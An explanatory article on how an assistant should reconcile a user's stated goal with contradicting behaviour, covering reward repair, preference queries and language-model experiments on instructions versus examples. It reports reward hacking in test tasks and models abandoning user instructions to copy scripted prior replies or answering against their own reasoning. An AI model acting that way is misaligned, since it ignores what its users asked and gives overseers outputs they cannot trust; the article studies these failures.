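Paul Christiano and colleagues used a version of this in 2017 for people comparing two clips of behaviour, with ε at 0.1. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes that they did not explain where the 0.1 came from, and estimates the figure from data instead. The formula prevents any choice from having a probability below ε / 4, so a single signal can no longer make a candidate 10²⁸ times less likely. With β at 1 and ε at 0.1, the flights give:

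| Evidence | Time-minded | Middle | Cost-minded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated goal only | 95% | 3% | 3% |
| Goal and one $1 booking | 49% | 1% | 49% |
| Goal and two | 3% | 0.1% | 97% |

After one contrary booking, the assistant considers it likely that Alice meant either her words or her booking, and very unlikely that she wanted the compromise. This is close to the result Krasheninnikov and colleagues wanted, and the method needs no simulated behaviour. However, the method does not cover the other trade-offs between the two inputs, so it would be a poor choice if Alice had exaggerated both times.

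After the second booking, the assistant goes by her behaviour and effectively ignores what she said. That is reasonable if her random choices are independent of one another, but not if they come from a standing habit. More bookings can't reveal such a habit, so the assistant would have to ask her.

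## Correcting the goal: questions and repairs

When Alice asks for the shortest flight and books the cheapest, her assistant can ask her a question or change the goal directly. A question is worth asking only if the answer could change what the assistant does. If a one-hour flight went on sale for $1 tomorrow, it would be the best choice under every reward being considered, and the assistant could book it without knowing what an hour is worth to her. Krasheninnikov and colleagues add that questions will probably also have to be relevant to what the machine is doing.

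### Choosing a question about the flights

With the usual four flights on sale, a different flight is best under each of the three candidate rewards. Multiplying the likelihoods gave the middle reward a 90% probability, but suppose the assistant distrusts that figure and goes back to treating all three rewards as equally likely. Its best choice without asking is then the five-hour flight for $2, which scores −35 on average, compared with an average of about −24 if it knew which reward was right.

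The assistant can ask Alice to choose between two of the flights. If she answers according to the Boltzmann model with β at 0.1, the six possible questions compare as follows:

| Choice offered | Information about her reward (bits) | Average improvement in the booking (points) |
|---|---|---|
| $1 or $9 | 0.65 | 7.1 |
| $1 or $6 | 0.64 | 6.4 |
| $2 or $9 | 0.62 | 8.2 |
| $2 or $6 | 0.45 | 6.2 |
| $1 or $2 | 0.24 | 1.9 |
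| $6 or $9 | 0.20 | 3.7 |

A bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. Identifying one of three equally likely rewards with certainty takes 1.58 bits.

Asking whether she would take the $1 flight or the $9 one is best for telling the rewards apart, but asking her to choose between $2 and $9 is best for the booking. This is because the middle reward scores the $1 and $9 flights equally. A traveller with that reward picks between them at random, so half the time the assistant ends up booking her a $9 flight she doesn't want. If the choice is between $2 and $9, she picks the $2 flight 82% of the time. Offering all four flights at once gives 0.69 bits of information, slightly more than any pair, but improves the booking by only 7.9 points.

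An assistant that kept its 90% confidence in the middle reward would see almost no reason to ask Alice anything. The best of the six questions would improve its booking by about a quarter of a point, and the other five wouldn't change it at all. Overconfidence therefore leads to a wrong booking and also makes the question that could have prevented it look like a waste of Alice's time.

### Questions about rewards

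*Active Inverse Reward Design* applied this idea to stated goals in 2018. It ranks questions by the quantity in the table's second column:

Information = H(answer) − average over R of H(answer | R)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the machine's uncertainty about the person's answer, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if it knew her reward. Without the second term, the machine would favour questions that people answer almost at random.

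The method asks a designer to choose between rewards by looking at the behaviour each one produces. In the paper's example, a designer adjusts her reward until an assistant picks a $7 nonstop flight. She forgets to penalise overnight flights and doesn't notice, because the assistant never wrongly picks one during testing. The machine then offers her two rewards, one that would book a $6 overnight flight and one that would book an $8 daytime flight. She picks the second, which shows that she dislikes flying overnight. Both flights are worse than the $7 one, so asking only for her best reward could never have revealed which of the two she prefers. For the same reason, asking Alice for her favourite of four flights has only four possible answers, while a series of comparisons could reveal any of 24 rankings.

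One type of question, the *discrete query*, is a short list of complete rewards. The other, the *feature query*, fixes most of the weights and lets the designer set the rest, perhaps with sliders. The researchers tried both on simulated designers, with 20 questions per experiment. One task was to choose among 100 flights described by 20 features, and the other was to move around a grid towards hot objects and away from cold ones. After as few as five questions, even randomly chosen discrete queries led to less regret in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design. Discrete queries chosen to be informative did substantially better than random ones. The machine could also learn a true reward in which features interact, although the questions covered only simple weighted sums.

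Simulated designers, not real people, answered these questions. They chose with a β of 0.5, and the machine assumed exactly that value. The paper warns that assuming too high a value can lead to overfitting. Questions about behaviour in the training environment also cannot reveal the weight of a feature missing from it, as lava was from Lavaland's training map.

### Questions about expectations

A person may find it easier to say what she expected to happen than to compare rewards. Mechergui and Sreedharan propose a method for people with false beliefs about the machine's world. In it, the machine asks only two kinds of question, "do I need to avoid s?" and "do I need to visit s?", where s is a particular state.

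The machine starts from its two lists of states, those that might be goals and those that might be forbidden. Both lists are too long, because a state can be off the best route without being forbidden. The machine therefore searches for a real-world plan that can break entries on the lists, with a penalty for each one broken. If the plan with the lowest penalty breaks nothing, the machine carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the person about the entries that the plan breaks, makes the ones she confirms into firm rules, and drops the others. The process repeats until a plan breaks nothing, there is nothing left to ask, or her firm rules cannot all be satisfied together.

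This keeps the number of questions low, because the machine never asks about a state that isn't in its way. Across five kinds of grid world, the largest versions had between 81 and 144 cells and needed between 2 and 14 questions on average. The slowest took less than four minutes. An earlier method for choosing questions solved none of the problems within its limit of 30 minutes. Mechergui and Sreedharan guarantee that their method never breaks an expectation if the answers are correct and the person's beliefs are known. In the tests, the answers came from the true list of expectations.

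They don't use demonstrations, but a demonstration could help to choose the question. Alice has booked a nine-hour flight, so the assistant could ask, "Do I need to avoid nine-hour flights?" If she says yes, her booking was probably a mistake and the goal can stay. If she says no, the goal needs to change. The assistant could instead skip the question and treat the booking as a "no", but if she had misread the timetable, it would drop a rule she still has and never ask her about it.

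### Adding a correction to the stated goal

An answer settles one case, and the machine still has to turn it into a new goal. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* does this with a method called Preference-Based Reward Repair, which keeps the reward a person wrote and adds a learned correction g:

R_new(s, a, s′) = R_stated(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

As before, s is the situation, a is the action and s′ is what follows. The correction starts at zero, and the method improves it in rounds:

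1. Train a policy to pursue the current reward.
2. Run this policy and a *reference policy*, which is some other known way of behaving.
3. Ask the person which she prefers in each pair of runs, one from each policy.
4. Fit g again to all the answers so far.

A neural network learns g by minimising three terms:

L(g) = L_pref + λ₁ · average over agreeing pairs of [g(τ₁)² + g(τ₂)²] + λ₂ · average over disagreeing pairs of g(τ₊)²

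Here τ₁ and τ₂ are the two runs in a pair, τ₊ is the one she preferred, and g(τ) is the total correction along a run. The first term is the usual error for learning from comparisons, and it is small when the corrected reward ranks the runs as she did. The second covers pairs that the stated reward already ranked correctly, and penalises any change to them. The third covers pairs that the stated reward ranked wrongly, and penalises changes to the run she preferred, so the method fixes these pairs mostly by lowering the other run's reward.

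This suits rewards that score some bad behaviour too highly, which the researchers say covers most known examples of reward hacking. In case a stated reward has other faults, they reduce λ₁ and λ₂ as agreeing pairs accumulate, so the comparisons gradually become the main influence.

Suppose an hour is really worth 50 cents to Alice, so the five-hour flight for $2 is best for her. The assistant uses her $1 booking as the reference and corrects each flight's score separately. The $9 flight scores highest under her stated reward, but she prefers the $1 flight, so the assistant lowers the $9 flight's score below the $1 flight's −82. The two-hour flight for $6 now scores highest at −24, but she prefers the $1 flight to that as well, so the assistant lowers its score too. The $2 flight is next at −47. She prefers it to the $1 flight, as the stated reward already ranks them, so the assistant makes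 no more corrections and books it. This time, the three comparisons lead to the right flight, although it is neither the one she asked for nor the one she booked.

The method can also stop too early. If an hour is worth $2 to Alice, the two-hour flight for $6 is best, but she still prefers the $9 flight to the $1 flight. The stated reward ranks these two flights the same way, so the assistant doesn't change it and keeps booking the $9 flight. The paper has an equivalent example. It also proves that, under strict conditions that include noise-free preferences, the policy is at least as good as the reference policy once it stops changing, though it may not be the best available.

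### Results of the repairs

The researchers tested the method on four tasks with faulty rewards:

| Task | Fault in the stated reward | Source of the reference policy | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watering tomatoes on a grid | A sprinkler makes dry tomatoes look watered | A policy trained to water only some of them | 361 |
| Merging traffic | Rewards average speed, so cars block the slip road | A few runs of a model of human driving | 361 |
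| Insulin dosing | Puts the cost of treatment before health | A few runs of a hand-tuned controller | 1,521 |
| Pandemic lockdowns | Leaves out political costs | Strategies that governments used | 6,241 |

They compared it with learning a reward from scratch using the same kind of feedback. On their scale, the reference policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 1. After two rounds, the repaired rewards scored substantially higher than every alternative on three of the tasks and matched learning from scratch on traffic, and they ended above 0 on all four. With nine runs per method, the repairs were significantly better than every alternative in at least one round on every task except traffic. No alternative was significantly better than the repairs once the comparisons had begun.

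The tomato task shows why starting from the stated reward helps. After 1,800 comparisons, the method that learned from scratch had learned to rate runs with more visits to tomatoes higher. It therefore rewarded standing on a tomato, and the agent stayed on one plant. When the repair method started from a random reward, it failed to reach near-optimal performance on this task. The stated goal can be wrong, but it has to contain some information about what the person wants.

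All the preferences came from a simulation that used the true reward. The researchers say collecting this many preferences from experts would be prohibitively expensive, and few people would compare 6,241 pairs of simulated pandemics in one round. When the researchers doubled the noise in the preferences on the tomato task, performance dropped.

### Could a demonstration replace the comparison?

The evidence in these experiments is preferences, not demonstrations. Three of the reference policies imitated recorded behaviour, but the recordings only gave the simulated person something to compare, and her answer determined the correction. That is probably why the quality of the reference mattered so little. Results were largely unchanged with a randomly initialised policy, and the researchers conclude that it matters more for a reference to cover useful situations than to perform well.

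To use demonstrations as the evidence instead, the assistant would have to assume that the flight Alice booked was better for her than the one the current goal recommends, though not that it was the best available. This is reasonable if she saw both flights, chose carefully between them and still wants the same thing.

But the assumption becomes less safe with each round, because the alternatives improve. When an hour is worth 50 cents to her, the $1 flight she booked is better than the $9 and $6 flights but worse than the $2 flight, so her booking could replace her judgment only in the first two comparisons. An assistant that always treated the booking as the better choice would lower the $2 flight's score too, and end up copying her. A demonstration can therefore show that a goal is badly wrong, but somebody still has to judge the later, closer comparisons.

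### Letting words and behaviour explain each other

*Masked IRL* tries to avoid questions altogether. It gives a language model an instruction, a demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points. The model uses the difference between the demonstration and the shortest path to complete the instruction, so that "Stay away" might become "Stay away from the table". A language model then marks which of 19 numbers describing the robot and its surroundings matter for the completed instruction. These marks are called a mask. While learning a reward from the demonstrations, the robot adds random noise to the numbers that are irrelevant according to the mask, and is penalized if the reward changes.

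In simulation, an earlier method that used the instruction only as an extra input needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to perform comparably. When the researchers deliberately left out part of the instruction, the language model recovered the intended meaning 76.4% of the time. Completing the instructions raised the masks' F1 score, where 1 means no missed or mistaken marks, from 0.67 to 0.78, compared with 0.88 for instructions that were clear from the start. On a real robot arm, with 1,200 demonstrations covering 50 preferences, the method had 44.8% less regret than the earlier one.

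These tests covered clear and incomplete instructions, not contradictory ones. The prompt tells the language model to keep the exact wording of the command, so the model can add "from the laptop" to "Stay away" but isn't supposed to change it to "Stay close". The mask records that distance from the laptop matters, but not whether more distance is better, which the robot learns from the demonstrations. The method in effect assumes that the command correctly identifies what matters and that the demonstrations correctly show how it matters.

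Given Alice's stated goal of "the shortest flight", the method would mark duration as relevant and price as irrelevant. Her cheap bookings are also long, so if the reward can't depend on price, the easiest way to explain them is that she likes long flights. The method has no step that would alert the assistant to the contradiction.

### How a repair goes wrong

A repair can fit one demonstration too closely. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person who keeps a coffee cup away from a laptop. A robot may learn to avoid laptops, when she wants it to keep liquids away from anything that water could damage. The method uses a language model to infer the broader intention, again by contrasting the demonstrations with other behaviour in the same scene. It then treats each new object like a familiar one that plays the same role. In four simulated tasks with more than 50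 new objects, this worked better than matching objects by similar appearance or similar names. But if the language model infers the wrong intention, the robot will apply the mistake to every new object.

In another example, the tomato task, the reference policy visited only three of the tomatoes. Without the second and third terms in the loss, the repair raised the reward for whatever the reference policy did, and the agent copied that policy instead of looking for the other tomatoes.

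A repair can also fix one case and break another. After the $1 booking, the assistant might infer that an hour is worth only 11 cents to Alice. On the old route, it would then book the ten-hour flight for $6 instead of the two-hour flight for $10, which is the opposite of what she meant by her stated goal.

A narrower correction doesn't necessarily help. If the assistant lowers the score of the $9 flight alone, it will still book a one-hour flight for $10 next week, because that flight's score remains −19. If it lowers the score of all one-hour flights, it will turn down one that costs $1.

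### Checks on a repaired goal

The simplest way to check a repair is to hold some evidence back. If Alice has made five bookings, the assistant can repair the goal using four and see whether the new goal predicts the fifth better than the old one did. A repair that fits one odd booking will usually fail this test, but one that builds Alice's bad habit into the goal will pass, because the habit will also show up in the fifth booking.

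Programmers check for broken cases by keeping a list of things that already work and testing them again after every change. Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build this into the repair. They leave a learned reward as it is and subtract a penalty around each state that a separate check has flagged:

R_new(s) = R(s) − λ · S(s)

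S is a sum of small bumps, one for each flagged state. Each bump fades as situations become less similar to its flagged state. Before accepting a new bump, the method tests whether it would lower the reward in a protected set of states from the demonstrations. If so, the method narrows or rejects the bump.

In that work, the demonstrations define the original reward and outside rules correct it, which is the reverse of Alice's situation. Her protected cases would be trips on which the assistant followed her stated goal and she was happy with the result. Someone has to choose these cases carefully, because Malomgré and Simoens allow new rules that contradict the demonstrations, and the test would block such a rule if the protected set included the demonstrations it contradicts.

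The assistant should also test the repaired goal on cases that would show whether the correction is too narrow or too broad. For example, a sound repair should reject the one-hour flight for $10 and accept the one for $1. If the assistant doesn't know what Alice would want in such a case, it can show her what the new goal would book before it spends any money.

For a machine that learns by trial and error, another check is to retrain it from scratch for longer. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* did this with its repaired rewards. The new policies still came close to the best possible performance on the traffic, insulin and pandemic tasks, and longer training improved the pandemic policy further. But on the insulin task, performance eventually got worse when training ran much longer than it had during the repair, because the comparisons had corrected only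 the faults that appeared in the earlier, shorter training.

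## Instructions contradicted by examples in language models

People specify a language model's task with a prompt, and rarely with a reward function. The prompt may contain an instruction that states the goal and examples of the behaviour they want. The model responds to both directly, usually without a separate step for inferring or repairing a reward function. When the instruction and the examples disagree, most experiments measure which of them the model follows. Researchers seldom ask which it should have followed, and the answer depends on who produced the examples.

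### An instruction against scripted replies

Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, built conversations that begin with a standing instruction from the user, such as to answer every question with "USA". The researchers then wrote the model's next replies, all of which broke the instruction in the same way, for example by answering "EU". After 1 to 50 of these scripted replies, the model had to answer a new question on its own, and could either follow the instruction or continue the pattern.

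Five of the instructions required a fixed answer to every question. Eight others set a real task, such as translating each question into Russian when the scripted replies had translated into French. The table shows how often each of the 13 models followed the instruction, averaged over all conversation lengths.

| Model | Fixed answers | Real tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89% | 57% |
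| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 62% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 26% | 32% |
| Kimi K2 | 13% | 54% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 11% | 22% |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 10% | 57% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 8% | 38% |
| Qwen3 30B | 4% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 19% |
| Hermes-4 70B | 2% | 4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 32% |

With fixed answers, four models went from following the instruction to following it 50% of the time or less after a single contrary reply, while Llama 3.3 70B still followed it 95% of the time after fifty contrary replies. Scores on a standard test of difficult science questions did not predict which models would keep following the instruction.

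There seems to be no direct replication yet on newer models such as GPT-6 Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5. The nearest later result, from *The Cost of Conversation* (2026), concerns models' own earlier answers. Models answered questions about videos while new clues arrived turn by turn. When a clue ruled out a model's previous answer, 14 open models repeated that answer 29% to 65% of the time, and four frontier models did so 15% to 29% of the time. Telling one of the open models to ignore its earlier answers didn't improve its accuracy.

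### What helps a model keep to the instruction

Models followed an instruction more often when the sentence they were told to say was agreeable or true. On average, they followed instructions to answer "I love being helpful" 32% of the time, against 18% for "I hate being helpful". The rates were 33% for "The earth is round" and 23% for "The earth is flat". Claude Opus 4.6 had the widest gap, at 87% for the agreeable or true sentences and 6% for their opposites. Camassa and Shiller attribute the difference to values the models acquired in training. A model could also reasonably doubt from the start that a user wants to hear that the earth is flat, and so need less evidence to abandon the instruction.

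Eleven of the 13 models did better on real tasks than on fixed answers. Real tasks require the model to attend to the question and produce varied replies, so Camassa and Shiller tested these two features separately on three models. In one test, the model had to label each question "science" or "humanities" while the scripted replies all read "economics". This task requires attention but produces one-word answers, and the models followed the instruction 43% of the time, close to their 39% for "USA". In the other test, the model had to ignore the question and write a few sentences about either a random animal or geography. The models averaged 57% on the animal version and 69% on the geography version.

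Camassa and Shiller conclude that variety protects the instruction, perhaps because a model can easily copy a reply that is always the same. This fits the results for GPT-5.2 and Gemma-3 27B, but Llama 3.3 70B did the opposite, following the "USA" instruction 99% of the time and the random-fact instructions only 51% and 73% of the time.

Models follow instructions much more often when they reason before answering. On fixed answers, reasoning raised Hermes-4 70B from 2% to 68%. It raised GPT-5.2 to 64% from either 10% or 17% (the paper gives both figures for the version without reasoning). On real tasks, GPT-5.2 went from 57% to 92%. But a model's answer doesn't always match its reasoning. In one case, Hermes-4 noticed that the earlier replies were wrong and decided that every answer from then on should be "USA", but still answered "EU".

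### Replies that the model gave itself

The scripted replies appear in the conversation as the model's own. If a malfunction caused them, the model would have produced them whatever the user wanted. They are then equally likely under every candidate goal, so by Bayes' rule they do not change the probability of any goal.

Suppose Alice tells a chat assistant to recommend the shortest flight for every trip she asks about. It instead recommends a nine-hour flight for $1, then recommends similarly long, cheap flights for her next two trips. These recommendations aren't evidence that she likes cheap flights, because the assistant made them. After giving the instruction, Alice only asked about new trips and didn't complain.

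Her silence is some evidence. As in the earlier example, say there is a 20% chance that her instruction is wrong. If she wanted cheap flights all along, she has no reason to complain. If she wanted short ones, she would complain sooner or later, provided she reads the replies. But there may be an even chance that nobody reads them, for example because a program sends the questions in a batch. After a long silence, the probability that the instruction is wrong is then

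0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.33

and no number of further replies can raise it above that. The assistant has probably been making a mistake, and it should recommend the one-hour flight.

Hermes-4 reached the opposite conclusion in one recorded chain of reasoning. The user had asked for translations into Russian, but 43 scripted assistant replies had translated into French. The model reasoned that the user's instruction was probably a mistake and answered in French. This inference would have been sensible if the user had written the examples, but they were the assistant's replies, so the model treated the assistant's errors as the user's preferences. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) classifies this kind of behaviour as "intent override", in which a model continues from its earlier response instead of responding to the current instruction.

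Following the pattern can be correct, however, because developers sometimes write sample replies in the assistant's name to show the model what they want. The model can't tell from the format alone whether they have done so. Camassa and Shiller tried to remove this doubt by having the user explain that she had scripted the earlier answers and that the model should follow the instruction once the scripted answers ended. Five of six models then followed the instruction more often, with Gemma-3 12B improving from 14% to 54%. But Llama 3.3 70B fell from 100% to 52%, and with only 15 trials per setting, the average change was not significant. The explanation also repeated the instruction, which may have helped by itself.

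### Examples that the user wrote

Now suppose Alice writes the examples. Her prompt asks for the shortest flight and then lists past trips on different routes. For each trip, she lists four flights and marks the one the assistant should have picked. Every time, she marks the shortest flight that costs no more than $5, although a shorter one and a cheaper one were both available.

The assistant might start out 90% sure that Alice means "the shortest" literally, with a 10% chance that she has a $5 limit she forgot to mention. If she has no limit, she picks something other than the shortest flight only by mistake, say 5% of the time, and is equally likely to pick any of the other three. If she has a limit, she picks the flight that fits it 95% of the time. One example then raises the probability of a limit from 10% to 86%, and two raise it to 99.7%.

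That is too confident, for the same reason as when Alice repeated a booking. She may have pasted all the examples from the prompt of a colleague who has a limit. If there is a 2% chance of this when she has no limit herself, the probability that she has one is 85% after two examples, and more examples from the same source won't raise it.

Even so, the assistant should probably change how it reads the instruction. Alice does want short flights, but her wording left out a condition. In the terms of reward-rational choice, the assistant had the wrong grounding for her words. "The shortest flight for up to $5" fits everything she wrote, and an assistant using that reading would pick the five-hour flight for $2 from the usual four. An assistant that dropped the instruction and concluded that she wants to save money would pick the $1 flight, which her examples don't support.

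Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, give a general version of this reasoning. They treat the instruction, which they call a description, as a prior belief that may be about the wrong task:

P(task) = p · Q_desc(task) + (1 − p) · Q₀(task)

Here p is the description's reliability, the probability that it is about the right task. Q_desc gives the probability of each task if the description is about the right one, and Q₀ gives the probabilities with no description. Examples help identify the task and show whether to trust the description.

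Nguyen and colleagues measure a task description's value by the number of examples it can replace. In one statistical problem with five unknown quantities, a very specific description was worth about 106 examples if it was certain to be right, but 4.7 if there was a 10% chance that it described the wrong task. Making the uncertain description more specific hardly helped, because nothing in the prompt could confirm it. When the prompt also contained 100 examples, the description's value rose to 83.5. They therefore recommend giving examples alongside any instruction that might be wrong.

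They also tested whether language models reason this way. The prompt listed a few numbers, described the average of the distribution they came from, and warned of a 10% chance that the description was wrong. The models had to predict the next number. Suppose the description put the average at 510, give or take 10, and four numbers that each vary by about 60 averaged 620. Bayes' rule would lower the probability that the description was right from 90% to about 19%.

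These descriptions were worth 5.0 examples to an ideal Bayesian predictor, but 0.3 to one that never revised its estimate of the description's reliability. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 matched the ideal when they could reason first, and Claude Haiku 5.5 got about two thirds of the way to it. The descriptions were worth only about 1 example to GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.6 when they answered without reasoning.

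So some current models can use examples to judge an instruction, at least when the prompt includes the odds that the instruction is wrong, which real prompts almost never do. The formula also treats a description as entirely right or entirely wrong, a limitation Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge. Alice's instruction was neither, because it was right about time but left out a condition on price.

### How the two combine inside a model

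If a model turned instructions and examples into the same internal description of the task, it might have one place to compare them. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) used *function vectors* to look for a shared description. A function vector is a pattern of activity recorded while a model performs a task. Adding it to the model's activity in another context can make the model perform that task, such as naming a country's capital, without any request to do so.

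For each of about 50 simple tasks, researchers extracted one vector from examples of the task and another from short instructions for it. Each vector comes from the 20 attention heads that contribute most. Attention heads are the components that move information between parts of the text. The two sets of 20 shared seven heads in the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models and four in the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding one, though for some models adding the same vector twice worked about as well.

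Instructions and examples seem to act through different, partly overlapping mechanisms, though the models were small and other methods might still find a common representation. Because the instructions always agreed with the examples, the study can't show what happens when they conflict. It does give some reason not to assume that a model weighs them against each other according to Bayes' rule.

Another experiment did create conflicts, using a single sentence as the example. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, to interpret one word as another, such as "letter" as "mouse". They then inserted a sentence, without explaining why it was there, and had the model complete another, such as "The cat chased the tiny gray ___". They used 870 ordered pairs of words.

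With the instruction alone, the model completed such sentences with the substitute word ("letter" here) with an average probability of 59%, compared with practically zero without it. Inserting a sentence that used the words as instructed, such as "The letter eats crumbs", changed little. An ordinary sentence such as "The mouse eats crumbs" made "mouse" more probable than "letter" again, as did a sentence that implied the opposite substitution. Without the instruction, the inserted sentences had almost no effect, so their effect depended on how they related to the instruction.

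Goworek and Dubossarsky suggest that the model may treat an instruction as evidence open to revision by later text. That is reasonable in principle, but the model revised the instruction too readily. An instruction to read "letter" as "mouse" doesn't forbid anyone from writing "mouse", so an ordinary sentence about a mouse doesn't contradict it. The researchers also point out that the instruction concerned how to interpret words, while the test measured which words the model produced.

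### Conflicts that models notice but don't mention

A model that can't determine whether the instruction or the example is wrong could still tell the user that they conflict. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with written instructions that contradict each other, such as a request for an email of exactly five sentences that must also contain at least ten. A conflict between an instruction and an example is probably harder to notice, because the model first has to work out what the example implies.

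When the researchers asked directly whether a request contained a conflict, the best models did well. DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.5% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 87.3% on a measure that penalises both missed conflicts and false alarms. But when the researchers gave the models the requests without asking about conflicts, GPT-4o answered those with one or two conflicts without comment 97.5% of the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mentioned the conflict most often, in 45% of cases. It asked what the user wanted in 36% and chose a solution and explained it in 9%.

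When an extra prompt told models to look for conflicts and ask about them, GPT-4o asked for clarification on 96% of requests with a conflict, but also on 40% of those without one.

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, found that 14 open-weight models acknowledged conflicts between instructions even less often. Among replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions, at most 2.92% contained wording that flagged the conflict or hedged. This figure excludes replies that followed neither instruction, so it would miss a reply that only asked a question.

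Which instruction the models followed often depended on the order. When a message contained two conflicting lines, these models followed the first 72% to 95% of the time. He and colleagues found the reverse in the models they tested, which were more likely to follow a requirement if it came later. An instruction's position may occasionally reflect a change of mind, but it usually has little to do with which version the user meant.

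### Following, reinterpreting or asking

Developers train models to rank instructions by source. Laddha and colleagues describe the usual ranking, which Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024. It puts system messages, which normally come from whoever runs the service, above user messages, and user messages above the output of tools such as search engines. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models on a similar order, with system messages first, then developer messages, then user messages. A policy placed first in the system message still lost most of its conflicts with later lines in every Qwen model tested.

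If a travel company's system message requires the shortest flight and Alice's examples favour cheap ones, the model should follow the system message because it ranks higher. Ranking doesn't help when Alice wrote both the instruction and the examples, because they have the same rank. The model then has to work out what she meant.

When the assistant's own earlier replies contradict the instruction, it should go back to the instruction and say in one sentence that those replies didn't follow it, so Alice can reply if she preferred the cheap flights after all. When Alice wrote the examples and one reading fits both them and the instruction, the assistant should use that reading and state it, for example by adding that it left out flights over $5. If no reading fits, or if a mistake would have serious consequences, it should ask her.

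How sure the assistant needs to be before it acts without asking depends on the penalties for questions and mistakes. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) assigns values to these penalties in a game where models build structures from coloured blocks. A correct structure earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and a question loses 5. If a question guarantees the right answer, asking earns 5 points overall. Guessing earns 10 − 20q on average, where q is the chance of being wrong, so asking is better when q is above one in four.

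Some of the game's instructions leave out a colour or a number. The model can fill the gap correctly by matching the previous structure every time with one speaker, but only a third of the time with the other. A good player would therefore ask the unreliable speaker about every gap and never ask the reliable one. In a version where the models rated their confidence instead of asking questions, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were clearly less confident with the unreliable speaker, and Claude Opus 4.5 only slightly less. When they could ask, none of them made good use of the difference between the speakers. GPT-5.1 asked almost no questions, Gemini asked each speaker about 12 in 20 rounds, and Claude asked one speaker 8.5 and the other 9.5.

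By the game's scoring, the assistant that is 85% sure of Alice's $5 limit should recommend the $2 flight. If it were buying a non-refundable ticket and a mistake lost it 50 points instead of 10, it should ask her first, because a question would be worthwhile whenever the chance of error was above one in twelve.

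## Whether the demonstration should correct the goal

The case for letting Alice's behaviour correct her stated goal depends on four premises:

1. What she says is evidence of what she wants and does not define it.
2. Her behaviour comes from the same wants.
3. In the situation where she acted, her behaviour is better evidence than her words.
4. The machine's model of her is good enough to work out what the behaviour means.

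If all four premises are true, a machine that keeps the stated goal ignores its best evidence and will serve Alice worse by her own standards. Suppose she asks for the shortest flight before she has seen any prices. She then considers all four flights and books the five-hour one for $2 with her own money. Hardly anyone would want the assistant to book her the shortest flight for $9 next time. But each premise is false in some ordinary cases.

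### Commitments, orders and rules

People sometimes state a goal because they expect to act against it. Suppose Alice tells her assistant, "Don't order me cake at lunch, even if I ask." She might ask for cake on 80% of days if she still stands by this, and on 95% if she has changed her mind. A request for cake is therefore almost no evidence that she has changed her mind. If the assistant starts out 10% sure that she has, one request raises that to 12%, and five in a row raise it to 21%.

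This doesn't refute the first premise, because a commitment is still evidence of what Alice wants. The assistant only has to recognise that her instruction already takes the lapse into account. She also needs a way to withdraw the instruction, and the assistant could reasonably ask that she do so the evening before, when there is no cake in front of her.

Safety rules are a stronger objection to correcting the goal. Drivers who roll slowly past a stop sign don't show that the rule requiring them to stop is mistaken, because the rule isn't a guess about what drivers want. In October 2020, Tesla added a "rolling stop" function to its driver-assistance software. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), a filing with the American road safety regulator, the car could pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles per hour if the driver had switched the function on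 and the car detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Tesla met the regulator twice in January 2022 and then decided to disable the function on 53,822 vehicles, although it knew of no crashes. Claims Journal's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 54,000 Vehicles That May Disobey Stop Signs* (2022) quotes Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, as replying that "there were no safety issues".

The drivers' settings showed what they wanted, and the lack of known crashes was some evidence about the risk. But wanting to roll through a stop sign doesn't give a driver the right to do it. If behaviour suggests that a rule is badly designed, that evidence should go to the people who can change the rule.

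A machine that learns from drivers may not make this distinction. InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore ‘No Turn On Red’ Signs* summarises a Business Insider investigation based on interviews with 17 current and former Tesla employees who labelled video clips. Tesla allegedly told some of them that the software should ignore signs banning U-turns and right turns on red, so that the car would drive more like a human. If that is accurate, the company was letting demonstrations correct goals that someone else had set.

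### Cake and avocado toast

In the lunch example from Krasheninnikov and colleagues, Alice asks for avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. She may have said "toast" only to impress her friends, or she may be giving in to temptation. If she is giving in to temptation, she eats cake on an impulse she would like to resist, and the second premise is false.

What she orders in private for the following week might separate these explanations. More lunches won't, because both explanations predict cake. Suppose the two start out equally likely, and the chance that she privately orders toast in advance is 10% if she said "toast" only to impress people and 80% if she is struggling with temptation. One such order then makes temptation 89% likely. These percentages are invented, but the test works whenever the two motives lead to different behaviour away from the table.

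Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, study the same problem on social media. In their opening example, a party guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that she would like more, when she actually hopes the host will take the bowl away. Online platforms often make the same inference when they treat time spent as a sign of satisfaction. In the paper's model, the platform's only goal is to make its users happy, so any harm comes from misreading them rather than from a conflict over profits.

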